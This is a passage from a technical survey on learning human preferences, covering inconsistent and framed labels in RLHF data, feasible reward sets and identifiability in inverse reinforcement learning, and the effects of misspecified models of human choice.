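Hidden context can at least have visible effects in the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted a range of possible rewards to each response in a set of chatbot comparisons, then measured how much of the variation in those rewards the response itself accounted for. Raters had judged some pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. The response accounted for 89 percent of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77 percent in the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent when the researchers pooled the two without labels.

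Pooling also made the reward model more likely to score harmful answers highly. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers from a chatbot, a standard reward model trained on the pooled data scored the harmful answer higher 25 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for one trained on harmlessness alone. One version of their method, which scored each response near the bottom of its range of possible scores, cut this to 13 percent with only a small loss of accuracy about helpfulness.

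### Scores that contradict comparisons

Asking people to score each response separately gives some information about the strength of a preference, but it doesn't solve the problem, because the format of the question is itself a frame. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both scores from 1 to 7 and direct comparisons for 500 pairs of responses. The two formats agreed on only 40.6 percent of pairs.

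That figure overstates the conflict, because most of the mismatches were pairs rated equal in one format but not in the other. The formats picked opposite winners for 14.2 percent of pairs, but that is about a third of the pairs for which both formats picked a winner. Some of this was ordinary disagreement between people, since one annotator's comparisons matched the majority of three others only 63 percent of the time, with half credit when just one side called the pair equal.

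The format also affected which chatbot looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both given by GPT-3.5-Turbo. They then used each model to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged the results by direct comparison, the comparison-trained model improved the win rate against a reference chatbot by 11.2 points and the score-trained model by 5.3. When people gave scores instead, the comparison-trained model improved it by 4.3 points and the score-trained model by 5.0.

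Later work found the same conflict in newer systems. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports widespread disagreement between scores and comparisons for every model it tested as a judge, especially on harder questions, where human judges were also inconsistent. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) suggests that seeing two responses side by side exaggerates minor differences in tone or style. Scoring each response separately avoids this but makes similar responses harder to tell apart, so neither format is clearly more trustworthy.

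*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment that changed only the wording of the question people answered when comparing two examples of behaviour. When the wording matched the preference model that researchers later fitted, the learned reward led to near-optimal behaviour more often. This is useful when researchers already know the right reward and can check the result. They can't check it for contested values, where wording that produces consistent answers may just be steering people.

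### How unstable are the labels?

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions within the same person's answers. In one data set, people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. For pairs of prompts worded differently but equivalent in meaning, 16.7 percent of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. This covers only three pairs, and some raters may have seen real differences between the prompts. But in another data set, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

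Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. Raters with below-average inconsistency gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the others, so the contradictions don't simply cancel out. As with the pension data, people who answer consistently seem to differ from those who don't. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is unknown whether removing inconsistent raters produces better reward models.

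Close comparisons seem to be the least stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. Their "slightly better" judgments were inconsistent enough that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones.

Random instability mostly shrinks the fitted gap. Suppose 90 percent of people prefer *a*, which gives a gap of 2.20, and one label in five flips at random. The share favouring *a* falls to 74 percent and the gap to 1.05, but *a* still ranks higher. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports this pattern in real reward models. Flipping 16 percent of labels halved the average gap in a small model, and flipping 33 percent halved it in a larger one. Yet flipping 10 percent lowered accuracy at predicting which response people preferred by less than one percentage point, so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably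 miss the problem.

Flipping the labels on the closest 30 percent of pairs did far more damage than flipping them on the clearest 30 percent. Frames probably also affect close pairs most, and because they push the labels in one direction, they can change which response scores higher.

Wu also asked 50 people to choose between chatbot responses, then sometimes showed them the response they had rejected as if they had picked it. They didn't notice the swap in 91 percent of 200 trials, and often justified the choice they hadn't made. This suggests that asking people to explain their choices is a poor way to check them. It doesn't mean that 91 percent of labels are wrong, since people had seen both responses when they chose.

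*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains four reward models together on conflicting judgments of robot behaviour and combines their scores with weights that depend on the behaviour. Its average results were better than those of single-model methods in all three groups of tasks tested, though not on every task. But the weights don't depend on who is judging or how the question is framed, so each behaviour still gets one score. If the same person prefers *a* in one frame and *b* in another, the combined model must still rank one above the other or score them equally.

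## The set of rewards consistent with behaviour in inverse reinforcement learning

In a series of decisions, people may take an action for what it leads to later, so their behaviour has more possible explanations than a single choice does. Someone who goes to the gym every morning may like the gym, like the walk or just want to get out of the house. Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to try to work out the reward function behind such behaviour. Since 2021, several have tried to describe every reward function that fits the behaviour, instead of picking one.

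### When is behaviour optimal?

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually model behaviour as a *Markov decision process*. At each step a person is in some state s and takes an action a, which brings a reward r(s, a) and leads to a next state s′. The chance of reaching each next state depends only on s and a. The person wants the highest total reward, but a reward one step later counts γ times as much, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each state. A policy is optimal if no other policy gives a higher expected total from any state.

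Suppose someone is either at home or at the gym, and each hour they can stay or go to the other place. We see them go to the gym whenever they are at home, and stay once they are there. Let γ be 0.5, so a reward an hour later counts half as much.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. If the reward depends only on the state, a different action changes only where the person goes next. The policy is then optimal if and only if, in every state, the person's action leads to a next state at least as valuable, on average, as any other action would. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write this condition as

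(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

R lists the reward for each state, I is the identity matrix, and the matrices P_π and P_a give the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R equals R + γP_πR + γ²P_π²R + …, which is the discounted total reward from each state if the person follows the policy. The condition checks only one-step departures from the policy, which is enough because if no single departure increases this total, no series of them does.

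In the gym example, the condition reduces to R(gym) ≥ R(home). The behaviour shows that being at the gym is at least as good as being at home, but not how much better it is.

The analyst also has to know where actions lead. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) gives the example of a person who would rather have a treasure than a carrot, but recommends the path to the carrot because the treasure is very hard to reach. An analyst who didn't know this would conclude that the person prefers the carrot.

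### A penalty plus a shaping term

Many more rewards fit if the reward can also depend on the action. Let V(s) be the discounted total that the person expects from state s. Taking action a once and then going back to the policy gives r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], where E is the average over possible next states. For an action the person takes, this must equal V(s). For an action they never take in that state, it can't be more than V(s), so it falls short by some amount ζ(s, a), which is zero or more. Rearranging gives

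r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − ζ(s, a),

where ζ(s, a) = 0 for every action the person takes.

Conversely, if we pick any number V(s) for each state and any penalties of zero or more for the actions not taken, the formula gives a reward that makes the behaviour optimal. It therefore describes the whole feasible reward set. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, credit the formula to Alberto Metelli and colleagues.

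The table shows three rewards that fit the gym example. All three have a penalty of 0.5 on each action not taken, but different values of V.

| | Penalties only | Gym reward | Home reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| V(home), V(gym) | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 4, 2 |
| At home, go to the gym | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| At home, stay | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| At the gym, stay | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| At the gym, go home | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The gym reward is 1 for each hour that starts at the gym. Under the home reward, either action at home has a higher reward than either action at the gym, but the same behaviour is optimal. Setting out for the gym has a reward of 3, but doing it again requires first returning home, which has a reward of −0.5, and the next 3 comes an hour later, when it counts half as much.

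### Rewards that no behaviour can rule out

Every feasible set contains the constant rewards, which also fit any choices under the classical assumption with ties allowed. In the formula, setting every penalty to zero and every V(s) to c/(1 − γ) gives a reward of c everywhere. Multiplying a feasible reward by a positive number, which amounts to a change of units, also gives a feasible reward, since this multiplies V and ζ by the same number.

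Researchers call the term V(s) − γE[V(s′)] *shaping*. It never affects the best policy. Suppose we add Φ(s) − γΦ(s′) to the reward at every step, for any function Φ. The person gets an extra Φ(s₀) − γΦ(s₁) at the first step, γ(Φ(s₁) − γΦ(s₂)) at the next, and so on. When we sum these, everything cancels except Φ(s₀), which depends on where the person started and not on what they did. The home reward is the gym reward plus shaping with Φ(home) = 3 and Φ(gym) = 0.

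### Noisy behaviour reveals more

An analyst can learn more from someone who sometimes takes the worse action, because how often they do so shows how much worse it is. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study people who choose action a in state s with a probability π(a|s) that rises with the total reward it leads to. This is a version of Boltzmann choice, the several-step counterpart of the Bradley–Terry model. The noise level λ sets how random the choices are. Cao and colleagues prove that each choice of V then leaves exactly one reward:

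r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] + λ ln π(a|s).

(In this version, V includes a bonus that the person gets for varying their actions.)

An analyst who knows λ can measure the last term, which replaces the unknown penalty. If the person at home goes to the gym 73 percent of the time and λ is 0.5, going is better than staying by 0.5 × ln(73/27), or about 0.5.

V remains unknown, as counting suggests. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, but the choice probabilities provide only n(k − 1) independent ones, which leaves n unknown, one for each state. The gym reward and the home reward would still produce identical behaviour.

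*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the standard form of Boltzmann choice leaves the same ambiguity. It also shows that assuming the wrong noise level only rescales the reward, although other errors in the assumed model of behaviour can be more serious.

This ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same, because all the remaining rewards rank the policies in the same order. Optimal behaviour identifies the best policies but usually not the order of the others. If the environment changes, however, the best policy can differ between the two rewards. Suppose roadworks force anyone who sets out from home to turn back, while the route from the gym to home stays open. Under the gym reward, a person at the gym should stay there, but under the home reward they should go home, where they could collect a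 reward of 3 an hour by repeatedly setting out.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. If either the discount factor or the effect of any action changes, even slightly, the rewards that fitted the old behaviour can disagree as much as possible about the new situation. (The only exception is a change of discount factor when actions make no difference to what happens next.)

### Watching the same person in different environments

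An analyst could separate the gym reward from the home reward by watching the person during the roadworks. The true reward must belong to each environment's feasible set, so the analyst keeps only the rewards that appear in every set.

Cao and colleagues show that two environments can be enough to identify the reward up to a constant. The person must have the same reward in both and choose noisily in the way described above, with a noise level that the analyst knows. The environments must also differ enough from each other. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that identification fails if shaping the reward with one non-constant function in the first environment and another in the second can produce identical rewards.

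The roadworks pass this test. Staying put has the same effect before and during them, so any shaping that fits both periods must use the same Φ in each. Setting out from home adds Φ(home) − 0.5Φ(gym) to the reward when the road is open and Φ(home) − 0.5Φ(home) when it is closed. These are equal only if Φ(home) = Φ(gym), so the reward is determined up to an additive constant. Watching someone with the same reward but a different discount factor would also work here. But if two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

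Amin and Singh study people who always choose optimally. Such people reveal less, so the analyst needs more environments and can never learn the scale of the reward. Amin and Singh assume that the reward depends only on the state and that an experimenter can make actions lead anywhere. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the person choose which state in each pair to stay in. Each round halves the candidates for the best state, and the same procedure finds the worst one. For each remaining state, the person then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the person is indifferent, which shows where that state's reward lies between those of the best and worst states.

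Because the experimenter can test all the states at once, about 21 environments are enough to determine the rewards of 100 states to a precision of 0.01, on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1. The method works for any reward function that isn't constant.

Real experimenters have less control, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They tried 100 mazes separately, using a standard rule to pick one reward function from the feasible set. On average, even the best combination of maze and settings got at least one square's reward wrong by more than 5.

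All these results assume that the reward depends only on the state, or on the state and the action. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that if the reward can also depend on the next state, some shaping leaves optimal behaviour unchanged however the environment changes, as long as γ stays the same.

### A frame as another demonstrator

Suppose the analyst treats each frame as a separate demonstrator with the same reward. A frame doesn't change where actions lead, so both demonstrators are in the same environment. The simplest case has one state and two actions, *a* and *b*, and ends after one choice. The person takes *a* in one frame and *b* in the other.

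If both choices are optimal, only rewards with r(a) = r(b) are consistent with them. The classical assumption produces the same false tie when it allows ties.

Under Boltzmann choice with the same noise level λ in both frames, the set of consistent rewards is empty whenever the choice probabilities differ between frames. If the person takes *a* 80 percent of the time in one frame and 20 percent in the other, the first frame implies that r(a) − r(b) is λ ln 4, or 1.39λ, and the second implies that it is −1.39λ. Rates of 80 and 70 percent are also inconsistent, because 70 percent implies a gap of 0.85λ. Letting λ differ between frames would make the 80/70 case consistent, since the person could be choosing more randomly in the second frame. The 80/20 case would remain inconsistent, because changing λ never changes the sign of the gap.

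This problem differs from the ambiguity in the gym example, where the behaviour was consistent but not informative enough. There, the set contained the true reward along with many others, and a new environment helped by removing some of the others. With contradictory frames, if *a* is truly better, the analyst has already excluded the true reward. Data from further environments can only remove more rewards, so it cannot restore the true one.

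Like the season in the hot chocolate example, a change of environment isn't a frame. Someone who sets out for the gym on most days but stays at home during roadworks isn't contradicting themselves, because roadworks change what happens when they set out.

### Allowing for mistakes of limited size

The obvious fix is to stop requiring every demonstrator to be optimal. Poiani and colleagues suppose that an analyst watches one optimal demonstrator and several weaker ones, and knows an upper bound on how far each weaker one falls short of optimal. A racing team might have such data on its professionals and its test drivers. If the optimal demonstrator takes *a* and a weaker one takes *b*, then *a* is at least as good as *b*, but better by no more than the weaker demonstrator's bound.

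In the formula, each weaker demonstrator limits the penalties ζ on actions that it takes but the optimal demonstrator doesn't. It therefore doesn't narrow the set if it behaves just like the optimal demonstrator, or if its limit is too loose. Poiani and colleagues also prove that estimating the set from samples is harder with weaker demonstrators than with a single optimal one.

For two frames, the analyst may not want to call either choice optimal. Suppose the person could lose at most U₁ by their choice in the frame where they take *a*, and at most U₂ in the frame where they take *b*. Then

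−U₁ ≤ r(a) − r(b) ≤ U₂.

If U₁ is zero, *a* is at least as good as *b*, as in the racing case. If both limits are positive, either option could be better.

*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) also allows a lower limit L on how much a demonstrator loses. If L is positive and the person loses at least L by choosing *b*, then *a* is better than *b* by at least L. A positive lower limit also rules out constant rewards, under which nobody ever loses anything. But the analyst must get these limits from another source, because the two choices don't show which frame led to a mistake.

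### Combining several imperfect demonstrators

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does not require any demonstrator to be optimal. The analyst specifies a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, then keeps the reward functions that satisfy every limit. To give the limits a fixed meaning, Kim and colleagues require each reward function's values to be non-negative and add up to 1.

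Kim and colleagues assume that the declared limits don't exclude any of the rewards they want to recover. Under that assumption, adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set or removes those rewards. A new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set if it spends enough time, relative to its declared limit, on actions that no other demonstrator has tried. They also give two guarantees that the truly optimal behaviour will be optimal or nearly optimal under the remaining rewards. The first requires some mixture of the demonstrators to come close to that behaviour. The second holds even if every demonstrator is poor, as long as each misleading reward conflicts with at least one demonstrator's behaviour.

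Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts. In one test, each demonstrator knew a single shortcut and ignored the others. They measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. A standard method that fits one reward to all the demonstrations barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, probably because it rewards whatever demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes.

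A small language model trained to score arithmetic done with five tools showed a similar pattern. Each of up to five demonstrators could use only one of the tools correctly. The model scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70 percent of the time on average, compared with 32 percent for the standard method. Giving every answer the same score would count as 50 percent.

The demonstrators in these tests made mistakes in different places, so at least one of them knew how to use each shortcut or tool. Frames might work the same way if each distorted a different part of a person's behaviour. But the method can infer little from two frames that pull one choice in opposite directions. With r(a) + r(b) = 1 and a declared limit of 0.1 for each frame, r(a) must lie between 0.45 and 0.55, so the analyst has assumed that the options are nearly equal. If *a* is worth 1 and *b* is worth 0,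 the set includes that reward only if the limit for the frame where the person chooses *b* is 1, and setting both limits to 1 excludes no rewards.

Kim and colleagues suggest tuning unknown limits by starting loose and tightening gradually. Their set also includes constant rewards, so they pick the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a much worse policy. If no such policy is available, they suggest using random behaviour. Random behaviour doesn't help with two opposite frames, because the average demonstrator takes each option half the time, just as a random chooser does.

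### Scoring rewards instead of excluding them

Lazzati and colleagues propose scoring each reward by how far the observed behaviour falls short of optimal under it. They call this *reward compatibility*, and a lower score means a better fit. In their example, a person chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. One reward gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0. Another gives the cake 1 and the other two 0. The feasible set excludes both rewards because both rank the cake first. But the first scores 0.01 and the second scores 1, so the first explains the choice much better.

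The motivation is partly practical, since Lazzati and colleagues prove that learning the feasible set can require seeing what the demonstrator does in every state, which is impractical for a task like driving. Their algorithm estimates the score of one proposed reward at a time. With high probability, the estimates are within a chosen margin of error for every reward the analyst might propose. If a limited number of known features determine the rewards and the effects of actions, the exploration needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

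Their proof that the feasible set is hard to learn is also relevant to framing. It uses a problem in which the reward depends only on the action, so the states work like frames. A demonstrator who takes the same action in every state is consistent with many rewards. If the demonstrator takes a different action in even one state, the only consistent rewards are those that give the two actions the same value, however many states there are.

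Scoring is much less sensitive to a rare exception. Suppose someone takes *a* in 99 of 100 equally common frames and *b* in the other. A reward of 1 for *a* and 0 for *b* scores 0.01, while the opposite reward scores 0.99. But the scores depend on how common each frame is, as the best-fitting ranking did. With an even split, both rewards score 0.5. Equal rewards always score 0, the best possible score, so an analyst who picks the reward with the best score will again conclude that the person doesn't care which option they get.

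## When the distortion is unknown or wrongly assumed

When an analyst doesn't know how a person makes mistakes, behaviour alone can't reveal both what the person wants and where they go wrong. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that the analyst needs further assumptions, however much behaviour the analyst sees.

### One behaviour, many planners

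Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function R plus a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner does the same job as a distortion function. The analyst sees only the result, p(R), and looks for pairs that would produce it. Suppose someone always takes tea over coffee. At least three pairs fit:

- The reward favours tea, and a rational planner takes the option with the highest reward.
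- The reward favours coffee, and an anti-rational planner takes the option with the lowest reward.
- The reward is zero for both, and the planner ignores rewards and always takes tea.

Every reward function fits every behaviour, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and produces that behaviour. Observing the person in new environments doesn't help here, although it helped to separate the gym reward from the home reward. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the analyst already knows what the person would do in every situation, and even then no reward function can be ruled out.

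### Why simplicity doesn't help

Any data have endless possible explanations, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

Given the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits a person's behaviour, a few more lines of code can run the planner on the reward to produce that behaviour. A few more can turn the behaviour into an indifferent planner, which ignores rewards and always acts this way. The pair with the indifferent planner is therefore never much more complex than the simplest pair. The same is true of a planner that maximises the immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

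Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner reverse it back also takes very little code, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the intended pair is a single symbol, but only if they already knew the pair. The argument holds for any language in which basic steps, such as reversing a sign, are short. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't make simplicity enough to identify the intended pair either.

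Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended pair is much more complex than the silly ones. It would have to specify, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If the conjecture is wrong, the intended pair and the silly ones tie in simplicity, so choosing the simplest pair still wouldn't identify the intended one.

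### How much depends on admitting every planner?

It is implausible that people systematically seek out what they like least, so we can try excluding planners that behave this way. Consider two options, *a* and *b*, with no ties, and two frames. In each frame, a planner can follow the person's welfare ranking, go against it, always take *a* or always take *b*, which gives 16 planners. The table shows how many of them fit the choices if *a* is better, and how many if *b* is.

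| Planners admitted | Person takes *a* in both frames | Person takes *a* in frame 1, *b* in frame 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 4 if *a* is better, 4 if *b* is | 4 if *a* is better, 4 if *b* is |
| None that goes against welfare in any frame | 4 if *a* is better, 1 if *b* is | 2 if *a* is better, 2 if *b* is |
| Also, each follows welfare in at least one frame | 3 if *a* is better, 0 if *b* is | 1 if *a* is better, 1 if *b* is |

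For the consistent chooser, two mild assumptions are enough to show that *a* is better. This is Goldin and Reck's consistency principle. The sweeping version of the argument therefore depends on allowing absurd planners.

For a person who switches, the same assumptions don't settle which option they prefer. Either the person chooses well in frame 1 and always takes *b* in frame 2, so they prefer *a*, or they always take *a* in frame 1 and choose well in frame 2, so they prefer *b*. Neither explanation is absurd, and the analyst needs some other reason to trust one frame over the other.

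### Assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredients *normative assumptions*. These concern which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and observation alone can't supply them. People seem to share many of them, since they often agree when judging each other's mistakes.

Bernheim suggests one such assumption, which amounts to requiring that every distortion disappear in some setting. Suppose an economist says that Norman, who never orders salad, really prefers it but orders other things out of habit. If no setting would get Norman to order salad, Bernheim would not accept that he is better off with it. This seems sensible, although it would also rule out a real bias that people never escape.

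Another approach is to look at how the person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls a bet from Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may want the money and think her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. These two rewards are opposites. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would have to know what the program's variables represent, and the parts of a human brain are not labeled with what they represent.

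We could also watch Alice play when she knows Bob's hand. That would probably settle it for a human Alice, but only because we already assume so much about how people think.

### When is a wrong model good enough?

An analyst who commits to a model will get something wrong, so it matters which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate treat a behavioural model f as a function from rewards to behaviour. If f predicts the same behaviour for two rewards, no data can distinguish them under that model. The ambiguity doesn't matter if both rewards give the same answer to the analyst's question, such as which policy is best.

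Suppose people behave according to another model, g. The true reward R produces the behaviour g(R), and the analyst looks for a reward R′ with f(R′) = g(R). Skalse and Abate call f *robust* to g if every such R′ gives the same answer as R. They also require that f can explain any behaviour g produces, and that f gives the right answer when it is the true model.

One of their positive results is that an analyst who assumes Boltzmann choice will correctly identify the optimal policies as long as people take the best action more often than any other, and take every action at least occasionally. Suppose the true order is *a*, *b*, *c*, and someone takes *a* 40 percent of the time, *b* 25 percent and *c* 35 percent. The analyst will wrongly rank *c* above *b* but will still put *a* first. By this standard, a frame that lowers the share of people choosing the better of two options from 80 to 60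 percent does no harm, but one that lowers it to 40 percent leads the analyst to rank the worse option first.

Assuming that people always choose optimally is much riskier. Skalse and Abate prove that this model is not robust to any error, because under it every mistake counts as evidence of what is best.

Their most striking negative result is about the discount factor. Return to the person who goes to the gym and stays there, and suppose their true discount factor is 0.50 but the analyst assumes 0.51. The following reward fits the behaviour under the analyst's assumption:

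| Action | Reward |
|---|---|
| At home, go to the gym | −100 |
| At home, stay | −49.5 |
| At the gym, stay | 0 |
| At the gym, go home | 50.5 |

With a discount factor of 0.51, going home earns 50.5, but returning an hour later carries a penalty of 100 × 0.51 = 51, so it is better to stay at the gym. With the true factor of 0.50, someone can earn 50.5 by going home and stay there, with a total discounted penalty of only 49.5, so the best plan is to leave the gym for good, which is the opposite of what the person does.

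Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can cause a large error in the inferred reward, except where actions don't affect what happens next. The example uses rewards as large as 100 to hide a penalty of only 0.5 for each wrong move. This is a worst case, and an analyst with grounds for ruling out rewards that differ so much in size could avoid it. But analysts rarely know someone's discount factor to within 0.01, and many people don't discount at a constant rate.

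### A more hopeful result

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reached a more optimistic conclusion. They measure a model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the predicted choice probabilities match the true ones and grows as the two differ more.

If actions can vary continuously, then for any data set one can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward is very different from the inferred one. The construction is contrived, because this person's behaviour departs from the model only at the actions that happen to be in the data.

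Under an extra condition, Hong and colleagues prove that

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

so halving the model's error halves the limit on the reward error. The condition is that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as the reward parameters change, with c measuring how sharply. Roughly, if raising a parameter has started to make an action less likely, raising it further can't make that action more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that breaks this condition, but report that many natural biases satisfy it. In grid worlds and a moon-landing game, with both simulated and human players, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

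Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. That assumption explains much of the difference between the two papers, because it rules out the shaping that caused the problem in the gym example. Skalse and Abate also point out that two rewards can be numerically similar and still lead to very different behaviour. The hopeful result would help little with contradictory choices anyway, because a model that ignores a frame strong enough to reverse people's choices is more than slightly wrong.

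Larger errors do matter in practice. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan and colleagues found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice damaged reward inference far more than people's irrationality itself did. One of their simulated people looks at most four steps ahead, and so walks to a nearby reward without seeing a better one further away. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann choice concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

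### Learning the bias, and watching someone learn

Researchers have also tried to learn the planner from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah and colleagues trained a differentiable planner, a model of planning that a computer can adjust gradually to fit behaviour. This could recover rewards better than assuming the wrong bias, but the learned planner was only an approximation, and replacing exact planning with it lost far more accuracy than learning the bias gained. They recommended combining data with existing knowledge of human biases. The loss of accuracy reflects the techniques of 2019, but better techniques won't remove the need for some starting assumption, which follows from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

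Some mistakes disappear with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who don't yet know what they like, such as someone trying different genres of film. An observer sees what the person picks but not how much they enjoy it.

Suppose first that the person is a *no-regret learner*, meaning that their average loss from wrong picks shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do well by predicting that the person's last pick is the best one. If a viewer loses at most 30 points in total from wrong picks over 1,000 films, and at most one point from any single mistake, recommendations based on this rule lose at most 31. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the full reward function. Someone who has learned to pick thrillers nearly every time reveals almost nothing about how much worse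 comedies are.

The observer can learn more from someone who chooses noisily according to their current estimates of the rewards, as long as those estimates become accurate over time. The observer can then infer how much the rewards differ from how often the person picks each option. Some guarantees for this kind of learner are still conjectures.

This could explain contradictory choices that fade as people gain experience, but a lasting framing effect breaks the first assumption. If *a* is better than *b* by one point and someone always takes whichever comes first, they lose an average of half a point per choice when each option comes first half the time, with no improvement over time. An observer who relies on the person's last choice will learn only which option came first.

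### Should analysts use models at all?

Economists disagree about whether to base welfare judgments on a model of how people choose. Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti have argued for using one. The supermarket example supports them, because P\* ranks the customer's second-best product last and a correct model of attention avoids that error. Without a model, an analyst also can't say that one frame leads to better choices than another. Benkert and Netzer argue that even standard welfare economics relies on a conjecture about how choice relates to welfare, and that eye-tracking or browsing records can provide evidence for a better one.

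Bernheim accepts that models are useful when there is good evidence for them, but thinks such evidence is rare. He gives three reasons, the first of which is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Suppose Norman and Norma agree that people discard options with a low first score, then take the remaining option with the highest second score. Norman thinks the first score measures how good an option is and the second how eye-catching it is. Norma thinks the reverse. Soup scores 6 and 9, pasta scores 8 and 5, and both pass the first test, so the person takes soup. Norman says pasta would have been better, while Norma says the person chose well. They predict the same choice in every case, so observing more choices can't show which of them is right.

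His second reason is that many different theories explain the same anomalies. The third is that behaviour varies so much with context that a failed prediction rarely rules out a theory. Some researchers found that New York taxi drivers worked less on well-paid days, as if they stopped once they reached a target income. Reference-dependence theory can explain this, but it typically predicts the opposite if the target is for leisure instead. Later work disputed the original finding, and the theory can explain either result.

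Bernheim's alternative is to apply P\* to the choices that don't rest on a misunderstanding. This can leave a conflict between choices unresolved, whereas a model-based analyst has to explain the conflict.

Bernheim seems right that economists seldom know enough to defend a complete model. His method also needs some theory of what people misunderstand, though a much less detailed one.

### Keeping every model that fits

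An analyst can also list several models of the distortion, discard those inconsistent with the observed choices, and pool the rankings that remain possible under the rest, as Benkert and Netzer do. This union of identified sets contains the true ranking if the true model is on the list.

Taking the union of the rankings allowed under each linking assumption makes the result less precise. In the decoy example, the three assumptions left one, two and three possible rankings. The largest set contains the other two, so the union has three rankings, and the analyst can conclude only that the target is better than the decoy.

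When models of the distortion contradict each other, allowing for all of them may leave no pair of options settled, even a pair that each model would settle alone. The person discussed earlier ranked four options as *c*, *b*, *a*, *d* and then as *d*, *b*, *a*, *c*. P\* leaves the 12 rankings that put *b* above *a*, while the theory that large mistakes come with smaller ones leaves two, both with *a* above *b*. The union contains 14 of the 24 possible rankings, and no pair is in the same order in all of them.

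Benkert and Netzer show that choices can fail to reveal which option is better when the correct model is unknown, even if each model alone would reveal the whole ranking. Suppose that under one model, choices in frame 1 reflect true preferences and choices in frame 2 reverse them, and that under the other model the frames are swapped. If someone chooses *a* over *b* in frame 1 and *b* over *a* in frame 2, the first model implies that *a* is better and the second implies that *b* is.

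A union of exact answers can also have gaps. In the highlighting example, the share of customers who prefer *a* was 60 percent if highlights only distort choices and 40 percent if they are informative. An analyst who considers only these two views should report both figures, because neither view supports 50 percent.

Some models can be added to the list without enlarging the set of possible welfare rankings. Suppose the analyst has a model under which complete data would always reveal the welfare ranking, but worries that the person may simply be rational. The original model assumes that at least one frame leaves the true ranking undistorted. A rational person with a different ranking would display it in that frame, so the data would rule out such a person. Allowing for rationality therefore adds no new rankings once the analyst has seen every frame.

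The analyst still has to decide what goes on the list. A short list may leave out the true planner, and a list of every conceivable planner rules out no rankings.

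## What adding frames does to the identified set

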